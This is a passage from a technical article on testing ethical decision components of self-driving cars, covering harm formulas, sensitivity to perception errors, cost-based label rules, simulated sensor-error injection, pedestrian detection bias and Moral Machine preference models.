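Using one set of constants for everyone probably understates the effect of the label, since a pedestrian has no vehicle body to absorb the blow. Published fatality formulas give a rough idea of the difference. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) lists one formula for pedestrians, based on German crash data, and another for people in the front seats of a car, based on US crash tests:

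pedestrian: 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in kilometres per hour

car occupant: (Δv / 71)⁴, where Δv is the change in speed in miles per hour

At 36 kilometres per hour, the first gives a 2.5 per cent chance of death. For a change in speed of 5 metres per second (11.2 miles per hour), the second gives 0.06 per cent. The wrong label divides the estimate by about forty, whereas it only halved the estimate when the constants were shared. The planners estimate serious injury, not death, so the factor of forty can't be assumed to hold for them. But it suggests that the constants may matter more than the mass. A tester can settle the question for the Geisslinger planner by running the scene with the two sets of constants in its public code.

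Other errors in class and mass hardly change the result for the pedestrian. If perception records her as a cyclist weighing 90 kilograms with her bicycle, her change in speed goes from 9.5 to 9.4 metres per second, and she stays in the group of people outside vehicles. Changing the mass of the automated car from 1,200 to 1,600 kilograms moves her change in speed from 9.4 to 9.6. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) reviews evidence that agrees with the formula here, and concludes that a vehicle's mass alone has no notable effect on pedestrian injury, even if the vehicle is much heavier. Mass matters more in collisions between vehicles. If the car is about to hit a stationary 12,000-kilogram lorry that perception has recorded as a 2,000-kilogram van, the formula gives the car's occupants a change in speed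 of 5.7 metres per second instead of 8.9.

The effect of a speed error depends on how steep the injury curve is. With the constants from *Learning to Drive Ethically*, overestimating the closing speed by about 1.2 metres per second raises the pedestrian's harm by 20 per cent, which is the whole margin between paths A and B. With the pedestrian fatality curve, half that error is enough. So two planners with identical sensors could differ in robustness simply because their engineers chose different crash statistics.

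The curves are also uncertain. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses published logistic curves of the same type for vehicle occupants, but uses the minor-injury curve only up to a speed change of 85 kilometres per hour, because above that it fits poorly with the curves for more severe injuries. A tester should therefore check that the speeds in a scene, including the incorrect ones, stay within the range where the harm formula makes sense.

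### Ten centimetres of position error

In the harm formula, small errors in speed cause fairly small errors in harm. But a small input error can make the collision probability in EthicAR's training cost jump, because that probability is e^(−D²/2) when the predicted boxes overlap and zero otherwise.

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is level with a pedestrian whose box is 0.6 metres wide, and the boxes are aligned. They overlap if their centres are less than 1.25 metres apart sideways. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the collision probability is 0.49 at a sideways distance of 1.2 metres and zero at 1.3 metres. Because the probability drops from 0.46 to zero at 1.25 metres, a ten-centimetre error can cause this change.

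For comparison, the table's last column uses a calculation with no overlap check. It gives the share of the bell curve for sideways position that lies within 1.25 metres of the car's centre, which is the chance that the two bodies overlap if the prediction is right. This calculation is closer to the Geisslinger planner's method, which works in two dimensions.

| Sideways distance | Standard deviation | EthicAR's formula | Share of the bell curve |
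|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 m | 1 m | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 m | 2 m | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1.3 m | 1 m | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1.3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0.39 |

In the last column, an error of ten centimetres changes the probability by at most 0.08. In EthicAR's formula, the same error can reduce the calculated risk to zero. The comparison of paths A and B showed that small errors in risk cannot cause a large loss, but a small error in distance can cause one through this formula.

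The prediction's stated uncertainty can also be wrong. At 1.2 metres, EthicAR's collision estimate rises from 0.06 to 0.84 as the standard deviation grows from half a metre to two metres, and it approaches 1 as the uncertainty grows very large. A prediction with almost no information about where the pedestrian will be could therefore produce an estimate near 1, or zero if the predicted position were ten centimetres further out. Understating the uncertainty makes the estimate too low. If the true standard deviation is 1 metre and the network reports half a metre, the estimate is about a ninth of what the formula gives for the true value. When the boxes overlap, the share of the bell curve instead shrinks as uncertainty grows, because a wider curve puts more of the pedestrian's possible positions outside the car's path.

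A tester can work out which scenes the jump could affect. A position error of half a metre can move a pedestrian's estimated position across the edge if the true gap or overlap is less than half a metre. These scenes include every close pass of a cyclist or pedestrian.

These sums show only what EthicAR's training penalised. To find how large an error changes the trained network's choice, the tester has to shift the pedestrian's position in the network's input. If the car waits when the position is correct and passes when it is wrong by 64 centimetres, the tester tries 32, then keeps halving the remaining interval, and after six runs knows the point of change to within a centimetre. This method assumes that the choice changes only once in the interval. A learned network's choice could change at 20 centimetres, change back at 30 and change again at 50, so it is safer to test evenly spaced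 errors as well. Each run should also keep the error in place for several steps, because EthicAR's choice depends partly on earlier input and a single jump might not affect it.

### How a perception network settles on a label

The perception network probably labelled the pedestrian a parked car with less than full confidence. Such a network usually calculates a score for every class and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which engineers treat as probabilities. It might give 60 per cent to "car", 35 per cent to "person" and 5 per cent to "sign". A separate rule then chooses one label, which in most systems is the class with the highest probability.

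Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, treat this rule as an ethical choice. Their alternative is to write a table of costs, with an entry for every way of confusing one class with another, and to pick the label with the lowest expected cost. If missing a person costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the software should say "person" whenever

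50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that a person is there. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If a patch of the image is 95 per cent likely to be road and 5 per cent likely to be a person, the expected cost of calling it road is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the expected cost of calling it a person is 0.95. The likeliest-class rule calls it road.

Chan and colleagues show that choosing the most likely class is equivalent to applying a cost rule that assigns the same cost to every confusion. Under this rule, mistaking a person for road is no worse than mistaking a building for a tree. An engineer who keeps the default therefore adopts a cost table without having to examine it. Only the ratios between costs affect the choice of class, so multiplying every cost by ten would not change it.

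The default also favours common classes when the network is unsure, and people take up few pixels in most street images. One correction divides each class's probability by how often the class occurs in the training data. If people make up 1 per cent of pixels and road 35 per cent, the uncertain patch scores 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 for "person" and 0.95 / 0.35 = 2.7 for "road", so the label becomes "person". Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood rule. It also implies a cost table, one that treats missing a class as a worse error the rarer the class is. This helps pedestrians, but it would help an equally rare class just as much even if missing that class endangered no one.

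The 2 per cent threshold works only if the network's probabilities match how often its detections are correct. If the network gives a certain kind of blurred shape a 1 per cent probability of being a person, but 4 per cent of such shapes are people, the rule will discard people it should have kept. A tester can check for this by grouping detections by their stated probability and counting how many in each group are real.

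### What happened with egoistic and altruistic costs

Chan and colleagues tried the idea on DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns a class to each pixel, using images from Cityscapes, a public set of urban street scenes. They wrote an "altruistic" cost table that gave priority to everyone in traffic, especially pedestrians, and an "egoistic" one that gave priority to the passenger's safety and comfort. They set the numbers ad hoc and didn't claim that either table represented its attitude accurately. They called the default, with equal costs, "robotistic". All three cases used the same network and differed only in the rule for choosing the label.

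| Cost table | Street: person pixels found | Street: "person" labels correct | Pavement: person pixels found | Pavement: "person" labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% | 39.4% |
| Equal costs | 95.0% | 89.9% | 93.9% | 88.4% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% | 54.8% | 95.1% |

With the egoistic table, the software missed almost half of the person pixels in the pavement area, where pedestrians are before they step into the road. A planner using these labels could distribute risk by the fairest rules and still endanger pedestrians, because many of them would be missing from its description of the street.

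The altruistic table produced far more false alarms than the default. For every 1,000 true person pixels in the street area, the default missed about 50 and added about 107 false ones, while the altruistic table missed 2 and added about 1,430. The altruistic table therefore added about 27 false person pixels for each extra true one it found. On average, that would be worthwhile if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 20 times as bad.

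Egoistic costs also produced a different kind of false alarm. They favoured the class "building", presumably because driving into a building hurts the passenger, and only 15 per cent of the "building" labels in the street area were then correct, compared with 81 per cent under equal costs. A car that wrongly detects a building in the road has a reason to brake, so egoistic costs might also make the ride uncomfortable for the passenger.

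The amount of needless braking that would follow is unknown. Chan and colleagues tested perception software without a planner, and they list the effects on trajectory planning and on combining several sensors as open questions. They argue that an unjustified emergency stop does much less harm than overlooking a person. That seems right for a single stop on an empty road, but a stop with a lorry close behind could injure someone.

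Pixel counts are also a poor measure of missed people. The network mainly missed parts of people who were partly hidden, such as someone standing behind a car. Missing the edge of a sleeve matters little, but the same number of pixels could be the only visible part of a child between parked cars. The researchers therefore also counted whole regions that the software missed or invented. As with pixels, the software overlooked almost no person regions under the altruistic table but invented many.

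Chan and colleagues don't recommend any table. They note that a strict reading of the German Ethics Commission's principle that protecting individuals comes first could forbid the software ever to mistake a person for something else. Because the network's probabilities are never exactly zero, software that followed this reading would have to label everything a person, and the car would never move. Any other rule allows some people to be missed, and a tester who accepts one should know the rate. A newer network would probably be unsure about fewer pixels, making the trade-off milder, but the researchers note that better technology doesn't remove the need for a decision rule.

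### One label or all the probabilities

A cost table in the perception software has to fix its threshold before the planner has computed the alternative paths. Suppose an object ahead is either a person or an empty cardboard box. One path carries a 0.30 chance of hitting it. The only other path carries a 0.05 chance of hitting a cyclist, who is certainly there and would suffer the same harm as a person ahead. If perception puts the chance of a person at 10 per cent, the likeliest-class rule reports a box and the planner drives towards it. The 2 per cent rule reports a person, so the planner steers towards the cyclist, although the chance of hitting someone is higher on that path (0.05) than on the other (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03).

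If the planner receives the probabilities themselves, it can compare 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 with 0.05. It drives towards the probable box, and would switch if the chance of a person rose above one in six. That threshold depends on the scene. If the other path were empty, any chance of a person would be a reason to take the other path. A single threshold for all streets will therefore be too low in some scenes and too high in others.

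The same argument applies to doubt about whether an object exists. Tolksdorf (2026) considers pedestrians whom a car detects late and has had little time to observe. High uncertainty about whether a pedestrian exists, and about her present and past movement, can cause the car to predict her path wrongly and then make the wrong decision about whether to intervene. Tolksdorf notes that some researchers propose carrying this uncertainty through the vehicle's software, for instance in a measure of risk that reflects limited knowledge.

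Keeping the probabilities also prevents double counting. If perception lowers its threshold for reporting a pedestrian because people are vulnerable, and the planner gives pedestrians extra weight for the same reason, their vulnerability counts twice. Neither team of engineers may notice. A planner that receives plain probabilities can keep all the ethical weights in one place, where a tester can find them.

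If all the class probabilities are passed on, the planner has to calculate harm for every plausible class of every object on every path, many times a second. It also becomes sensitive to errors in those probabilities, which a single label would have hidden. In the example with the box, the planner makes the wrong choice if the reported probability is 10 per cent and the true one is 20 per cent. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in the modelling of risk automatically influences the ethical decision, and a bias in class probabilities would do the same.

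The maximin principle causes a harder problem because it ignores probability. Nearly every object has some small probability of being a person. If the planner counts every possible class, the worst harm on almost any path will be an injury to a person, and the principle will hardly distinguish one path from another. The planner could ignore classes below some minimum probability, but that brings back a threshold, and with it the question of how much harm could result from missing a person. It could instead apply the maximin principle to expected harm, which would be simpler but would remove much of the reason for using the principle.

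Passing on the label probabilities seems the better design for a planner like Geisslinger's, which calculates risk on each path, as long as someone checks the probabilities against real detections. The planner's average-risk and equality terms can use them without a new ethical rule. EthicAR would need new inputs and retraining because its network can't receive "10 per cent likely to be a person". Until then, a tester can run it on the same scene once for each plausible label. If the choice stays the same, doubt about the label doesn't matter in that scene. If the choice changes, the tester can multiply each outcome by the probability of its label to see how much risk the single label concealed.

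## Inject sensor errors into simulated driving

Calculating which errors would change a choice does not show how often sensors make those errors, how long they last or what happens to road users afterwards. To find out, a tester runs the decision component in a simulator, adds realistic errors to its input and records who gets hurt. The experiments described here all used ordinary driving software, so their methods would work for an ethical planner but their scores would not apply to one. There is no known test of the Geisslinger planner, EthicAR or any other ethical planner under injected sensor error, although one may exist.

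### Run every scene twice

The basic experiment runs the same scene twice. In the clean run, the component receives the simulator's object list, which is exactly right. In the faulty run, it receives that list with errors added. Both runs use the same random seed, the number the simulator uses to generate chance events, so any difference in the car's behaviour should come from the errors.

1. Pick the scenes, including some where the calculated reversal margin is small.
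2. Do the clean run and save the component's choice at every step.
3. Do the faulty run with the same seed, and save both the true scene and the faulty list.
4. Find the first step at which the choices differ, then compare what happened to each road user.
5. Repeat with many seeds, because one pair shows only one draw of the errors.

A shared seed can fail to keep the clean and faulty runs comparable if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence. When the error generator takes numbers from that sequence, later events change too, and a pedestrian who waited in the clean run may step out in the faulty one. The error generator therefore needs its own sequence. The tester can check this by switching on the generator with every error set to zero, which should reproduce the clean run.

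Some decisions also flip without any meaningful sensor error. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a braking controller that chooses between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. Shifting the camera image by a single pixel changed its action in about 1 per cent of frames. A 1 per cent flip rate under sensor noise would therefore be little evidence that the noise itself affected that controller's decisions.

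### When recorded data are enough

An open-loop test on recorded data is enough to tell whether a sensor error changes the system's choice at a given moment. The test needs few resources, can cover thousands of real scenes, and lets the tester trace each changed choice to a particular error.

Testing whether a sensor error flips a single decision can't show what the flip leads to. Suppose the car is behind a cyclist when her measured position jumps half a metre towards the kerb, and the component decides to overtake. If the error disappears a moment later, the car may drop back safely, or it may already be alongside her with a lorry approaching. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that replanning can compensate for errors in a closed-loop test. A series of small errors can also gradually move the car too close to someone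 without flipping any single decision.

The same paper proposes two measures for judging perception errors before a full planner is available. For a false detection, the tester adds up the speed the car would lose by braking for an object that isn't there. For a missed detection, the tester records the hardest braking the car would need once it detected the object. These measures help sort errors by urgency, but they cover only braking, so they would not reveal a swerve that shifts risk from one person to another.

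A sensible order is to screen many scenes in open loop, then use closed loop to run the scenes where the decision flipped, plus a random sample of the others to catch errors that build up slowly.

When closed-loop tests feed a planner simulated camera images, the way the simulator draws the scene can affect the results. *RECAST* (2026) ran one image-based planner in scenes that differed only in how the simulator drew the other vehicles. The planner avoided collision in 22.2 per cent of runs with one drawing method and 63.0 per cent with the other. A tester who used only the first method could have blamed the planner for faults in the images. Pairing clean and faulty runs helps only partly, because if the planner already crashes in the clean run, the tester can learn little from the faulty one.

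### Build the errors from measurements

Planners that work from an object list, such as Geisslinger's, don't need pictures. A tester can add errors to the list directly, using a perception error model. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed replacing a simulated car's sensors and perception software with such a model. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it in one line:

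perceived world = true world + error

The model takes the true object list from the simulator and returns a list like the one the real sensors and software would have produced. Piazzoni and colleagues developed a procedure for fitting these models to measured data and tried it with an open-source driving system and public recordings. They cite another team's argument that a test doesn't need realistic images if the planner's input has the same distribution of errors as on the road. That seems right for a planner that takes an object list, but the approach doesn't help with an end-to-end network, which has no list to alter.

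To build the model, the tester needs recorded drives in which people have marked the true position and class of every object. The tester runs the perception software on the recordings, matches its detections to the true objects and tabulates the differences. For each set of conditions, *CoPEM* (2022) separately models the probability that perception detects an object and the distribution of errors in the object's position, size and other values. For example, objects just ahead of the car might be detected more often and with smaller errors than objects farther away.

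For a decision component that weighs harm, the conditions should include at least class, distance, lighting and weather. The tester also needs a table of label errors showing how often perception records a cyclist as a pedestrian, a car or a sign, since each error affects the planners differently. Position errors need a direction as well as a size. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a detected box can be nearer than the real object, further away or off to one side, and that the usual overlap score may be a poor indicator of safety.

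Some combinations, such as wheelchair users at night in rain, will have few recordings or none. Filling the gap with the average for all pedestrians would give these people a detection rate that nobody has measured for them. Trying a range of rates is better, along with reporting how low the detection rate can fall before the car's choices become dangerous.

### Errors that last

Drawing a new error independently in each frame is the simplest way to add errors, but it makes the test too easy. Real misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose perception reports ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in five given frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the average miss lasts ten frames at the same overall rate, the chance is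 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 per cent. Missing the pedestrian for half a second is then over 6,000 times as likely, but a report that gave only the miss rate would not distinguish the two cases.

A planner can compensate for a single missing frame by remembering the previous one, but a longer gap can lead to a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a motorway. When the vehicle in front disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 18 metres in that time. The study examined attacks, but a dirty sensor that caused the same gap would presumably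 have the same effect on this controller.

Measurement errors also need to persist across frames. If the error in sideways position is independent in each frame and has a standard deviation of half a metre, a planner that averages ten frames reduces that standard deviation to about 16 centimetres. But if a badly calibrated camera places every cyclist half a metre too far to the right, averaging more frames doesn't reduce the error.

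Sensors can also fail together. If a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) each miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames, and their failures are independent, both miss her in 1 per cent. But if a parked van hides her from both sensors in 5 per cent of frames, and only their remaining failures are independent, both miss her in about 5.3 per cent. Piazzoni and colleagues model the sensors and perception software as a single unit, so the measured errors should already include shared failures, but a tester who models each sensor separately has to add them.

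For each condition, the model can represent the timing of errors with the chance that perception loses an object it detected in the previous frame and the chance that it recovers one it had lost. In the pedestrian example, these chances are about 1.1 per cent and 10 per cent.

### Which pedestrians perception misses

Several studies of ordinary detection software suggest that miss rates differ between groups of pedestrians, most clearly for children. A perception error model with one detection rate for all pedestrians cannot represent such differences.

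*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared miss rates across detection methods, most of them older than today's neural networks. On average, the methods missed children 1.3 times as often as adults. They missed women more often than men in 24 of 33 methods, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with eight deep-learning detectors and four sets of street images. Two people labelled apparent age and gender, and one image set already had labels for skin tone. The labels covered 8,311 images.

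| Comparison | Average gap in the share missed |
|---|---|
| Children and adults | 20.14% |
| Men and women | 1.19% |
| Darker and lighter skin | 0.44% |

The researchers describe these figures as differences between shares, so they appear to be percentage points. Obstructed views are unlikely to explain the gap for children, because Li and colleagues included only pedestrians who were hardly obscured and at least 50 pixels tall in the image. Size could still explain part of the gap, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

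At night, the detectors missed significantly more women than men, a difference that nearly disappears in the average over all conditions. Brighter scenes could improve both detection and fairness, so better lighting or a better night sensor might help everyone.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a detection network on artificially darkened images from FACET, a set of photographs of people labeled by skin tone. With 1,000 images for each skin tone, the network generally found more of the people with lighter skin, but its confidence in correct detections didn't differ significantly between skin tones. Darkening the images made detection worse for every skin tone. This result doesn't contradict the small gap that Li and colleagues found in street images, because FACET isn't driving footage. Their comparison had only 3,513 skin-tone labels, all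 from images taken in the United States.

None of these studies tested the perception system of a car in service, which may combine cameras with other sensors, so a tester should measure the miss rates of the system being tested. The gap between adults and children is large enough to justify a separate rate for children. Suppose perception misses 10 per cent of adults and 30 per cent of children, and a tenth of pedestrians are children. The average miss rate is then 12 per cent, and a simulation that used it for everyone would understate the rate for children by a factor of 2.5.

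The Geisslinger planner leaves age out of its harm formula, but this does not protect a child who is missing from the object list.

### Better detection can lead to worse choices

Counting detection errors isn't enough to predict how a planner will behave. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that one planner may handle wrong labels badly and false detections well, while another does the reverse. An error also matters only if it involves something that affects the car's next move.

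*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a low-compute perception mode with a fuller one, using PDM-Closed, a planner for ordinary driving. In the average scene, about 18.5 tracked objects lay within the camera image. The low-compute mode kept 5.4 of them and added 0.83 false detections, while the fuller mode kept 7.7 and added 1.68. The choice of mode changed the planner's safety score in 45 scenes, and the fuller mode gave the worse score in 44.4 per cent of them.

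False detections caused most of the changes. When the researchers removed them, leaving only differences in missed objects, the safety score changed in 6 scenes instead of 45. Their test represented every false detection as a stationary object of typical size for its class, which may have made false detections more disruptive than they would be on the road. The test was also open-loop, so the planner had no chance to recover. Even so, a developer who looked only at the number of real objects found would have chosen the fuller mode without noticing how false detections affected the safety score.

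Pham Cong and colleagues used the planner to identify where a missed object would matter. Their method places a hypothetical object at one position after another on a grid and checks whether the planner's action would change. The car then processes the parts of the image where the action would change at high resolution, along with the detections on which its current action depends.

The purpose was to save computing power, but the experiment also measured decision flips. Compared with high-resolution perception of the whole image, low-resolution perception changed the braking controller's action in 7.3, 14.7 and 21.2 per cent of frames in three sets of driving recordings. The new method reduced this to 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 per cent. Most frames required no braking, so these averages include many scenes in which almost any perception would be adequate. A flip rate for an ethical component should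 therefore be reported with a separate figure for scenes where the options expose people to different risks.

The method was less successful at finding pedestrians and cyclists. In the three sets, it found 41, 51 and 75 per cent of all the objects that required braking and that low resolution had missed, but only 24 to 45 per cent of the pedestrians and cyclists among them. The hypothetical object was the size of a vehicle, so a tester concerned with pedestrians should repeat the probing with one the size of a person.

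The researchers also ran a closed-loop test on 155 simulated routes with three seeds each, for a total of 465 runs. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4 per cent of runs with their method, 1.1 per cent with high resolution and 1.5 per cent with low resolution. These rates amount to about two, five and seven collisions, too few to rank the systems by safety. The evidence on unnecessary hard braking is stronger. The vehicle braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run with their method, 3.97 times with high resolution and 4.25 times with low resolution.

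A tester could use the same probing on EthicAR, which has no internal risk values to inspect. They would add a pedestrian to the network's input at each point of a grid and map where the chosen speed or sideways position changes. The map would show where missing a pedestrian affects the choice, and where a pedestrian should affect it but doesn't.

Testing with one object at a time may not be enough for an ethical planner. Pham Cong and colleagues' mathematical guarantee depends partly on their controller responding only to the object that demands the hardest braking, so objects that have no effect individually have no effect together. Geisslinger's planner averages risk over everyone on the list, so two falsely detected bystanders might change a decision that neither would change alone. The tester should therefore also test pairs and small groups.

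### Failed and blocked sensors

In *S-RAF*, Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) tested how sensor faults affect three learned driving agents from public competitions held in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They ran the agents on a busy route in the CARLA simulator, then repeated the route with one kind of fault at a time. The faults included black and white specks in the camera image, dirt on a sensor, dead lidar beams, bad weather and random noise in satellite positioning.

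The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. The table gives each agent's clean score out of 100, then the percentage of that score it kept under each fault. When one kind of fault had several runs, the researchers used the worst.

| | LBC (2020) | NEAT (2021) | InterFuser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
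| Specks in camera image | 47.2% | 0.1% | 23.9% |
| Camera partly covered | 24.1% | 14.5% | 93.2% |
| Lidar partly covered | no lidar | no lidar | 29.0% |
| Lidar beams lost | no lidar | no lidar | 80.4% |
| Bad weather | 21.6% | 72.3% | 23.9% |
| Noise in satellite positioning | 99.9% | 57.0% | 54.6% |

InterFuser, which had the most sensors, drove best overall, both with and without faults. Despite its extra sensors, specks in the camera image cut its score by three-quarters. NEAT practically stopped functioning under the same fault.

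The percentages can make a poor driver look good. With specks in the image, LBC kept almost half its clean score, twice the share that InterFuser kept. But LBC's clean score was so low that InterFuser scored slightly higher with the specks than LBC did without them. Omeiza and colleagues warn that LBC isn't a safe agent despite its good ratios.

The more serious drawback for an ethical component is that the score combines progress with safety. An agent that stops at the kerb when its camera fails and one that keeps going and hits a cyclist both lose most of their score. A tester could keep the same faults and record the harm to each road user instead. The test also needs repeated runs, because taking the worst result for each fault makes faults that are tried more often look worse.

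### Wrong information about lights and signs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, taught several planners to use information about traffic lights and road signs, then tested one of them, LTF, with errors in that information. LTF scored 25.1 on a driving benchmark without the information and 28.9 with accurate information. The researchers added noise to the estimated distance of lights and signs, removed some at random and inserted false ones. The score fell smoothly as the errors increased, but stayed above 25.1 at every level they tried.

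On average, this planner did better with imperfect information about lights and signs than with none. The average could still hide a few dangerous scenes, such as one in which the planner misses a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. The researchers don't list wrong labels among the errors they injected, although their results suggest that labels matter most. A version that learned where lights and signs were, but not what they meant, scored only 26.2. Labeling a red light as green would therefore be a natural next test.

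### Road users hidden from view

A person behind a parked van is missing from the object list even when every sensor works. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *BeyondSight* that about 30 per cent of road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, are completely hidden from the sensors at any moment. They found that SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving network, dropped road users once they were out of sight. Standard benchmarks encourage this because they count a correct guess about a hidden person as a false detection.

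BeyondSight extends SparseDrive to keep an estimate of where a hidden road user is. To train and test it, the researchers filled in the missing stretches of each person's path from the positions before and after. BeyondSight reduced the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. On 600 samples in which a hidden road user came near the car's planned path, the collision rate was 0.163 for SparseDrive and 0.08 for BeyondSight.

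The second result, an apparent halving of the collision rate, is plausible but hardly established. The main results give this rate as a percentage. If the same applies here, the rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08 per cent of 600 samples, or from about one collision to about half of one. A fraction is possible because the measure averages over several time spans. The test was also open-loop, so it counted planned paths that would have crossed a recorded road user, not simulated crashes.

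Papais and colleagues acknowledge that remembering people has a drawback. If a hidden pedestrian turns back, the software may keep her on the list in a place she has left, which replaces a missed detection with a false one. The filled-in paths assume fairly continuous movement, so the benchmark can't measure how often this would happen when people stop or turn abruptly.

BeyondSight keeps track only of people it has already detected. To protect a child who was already behind the van when the car arrived, the planner has to consider who might be there. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) track every position a hidden road user could occupy, so that the car always has a safe response if one emerges. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) keep the probability of a dangerous encounter below a chosen tolerance. Setting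 that tolerance is an ethical choice, like setting Geisslinger's maximum acceptable risk, and the people exposed to the risk are mostly pedestrians.

Nyberg and colleagues assume that perception correctly detects everything in the car's line of sight, so their guarantee wouldn't cover someone who has stepped into view but hasn't yet been recognised. A tester can combine occlusion with late detection by having a pedestrian emerge from behind a van and varying the delay before she appears on the object list, for example from zero to 0.8 seconds. The shortest delay at which the car can no longer stop in time shows how much detection delay the planner's caution can compensate for.

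### Measure who bears the added harm

The *decision-flip rate* is the share of paired runs in which the component's choice changes. The tester has to define what counts as a change, because two paths are almost never identical. When Pham Cong and colleagues probed PDM-Closed, they treated paths within half a metre of each other as the same. Half a metre matters when passing a cyclist, so an ethical test might instead record whether the car waits, passes close or passes wide.

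A flip may be an improvement. In frames where Pham Cong and colleagues' method disagreed with high-resolution perception, the human labels matched the method in 61 to 72 per cent of cases and high-resolution perception in 21 to 33 per cent. Evaluations therefore need to report a measure of consequences alongside the flip rate.

*Added harm* is the total harm in the faulty runs minus the total in the clean runs. The tester must calculate it from the true scene, because the faulty list leaves out anyone perception missed. In an open-loop test, where no collisions happen, the tester can compare the true risk of the two chosen paths instead.

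The tester then breaks down the added harm by group, such as the car's occupants, people in other vehicles, cyclists, adult pedestrians and children. In this invented example of 1,000 paired runs, each collision between vehicles causes a total harm of 0.05 to the people inside them, and each collision with a pedestrian causes the pedestrian a harm of 0.20.

| | Clean runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
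| Collisions between vehicles | 16 | 8 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 4 | 12 |
| Collision rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Harm to people in vehicles | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Harm to pedestrians | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Total harm | 1.60 | 2.80 |

Sensor errors have halved the harm to people in vehicles and tripled the harm to pedestrians, raising total harm by 75 per cent. The collision rate is the same, so the component would appear robust in a test that reported only that rate.

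Pairing the runs helps the tester judge whether such a shift is due to chance. Suppose the four pedestrian collisions in the clean runs also happen in the matching faulty runs. Then the errors changed the outcome for pedestrians in eight pairs, each time for the worse. If the errors were equally likely to help or hurt, all eight changes would go the same way in only about one in 128 tests. If none of the four collisions recurs, twelve pairs got worse and four got better, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about one in 13 tests. The totals in the table are the same in both cases, so the tester has to keep the result of every pair.

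Measuring the effect of sensor errors on smaller groups takes more runs. If a tenth of the pedestrians in these scenes are children and the errors affect everyone equally, the eight extra collisions would include about one child, and even a doubled rate for children would be undetectable. The tester can run many more scenes with children near the road, then weight the results by how common such scenes are in real traffic.

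## Test models that learned from people's moral answers

The planners discussed so far estimate harm from crash statistics. Another way to build a decision component is to show people crash dilemmas, record whom they would spare, and train a model to predict their answers. Researchers have tested such models on written and simulated dilemmas, but there is no known test in a car or with sensor errors added.

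### From a dilemma to a prediction

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a survey about driverless cars that can't avoid a fatal crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, one group dies if the car stays on course and another dies if it swerves, and the respondent clicks on the outcome they prefer. The survey varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

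Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference in the chance of sparing a character, averaged over all other factors. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but only weakly preferred sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers. Preferences differed substantially between three clusters of countries.

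Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model that predicts these answers. They encode each outcome as a list of 24 counts, covering how many characters of each type survive and details such as how many of them were crossing on red. A fixed table converts the counts into 18 features, such as "young", "old" and "doctor". Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. The chance that the respondent chooses to swerve is then

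P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₀))

where u₁ is the utility of swerving and u₀ is the utility of staying on course.

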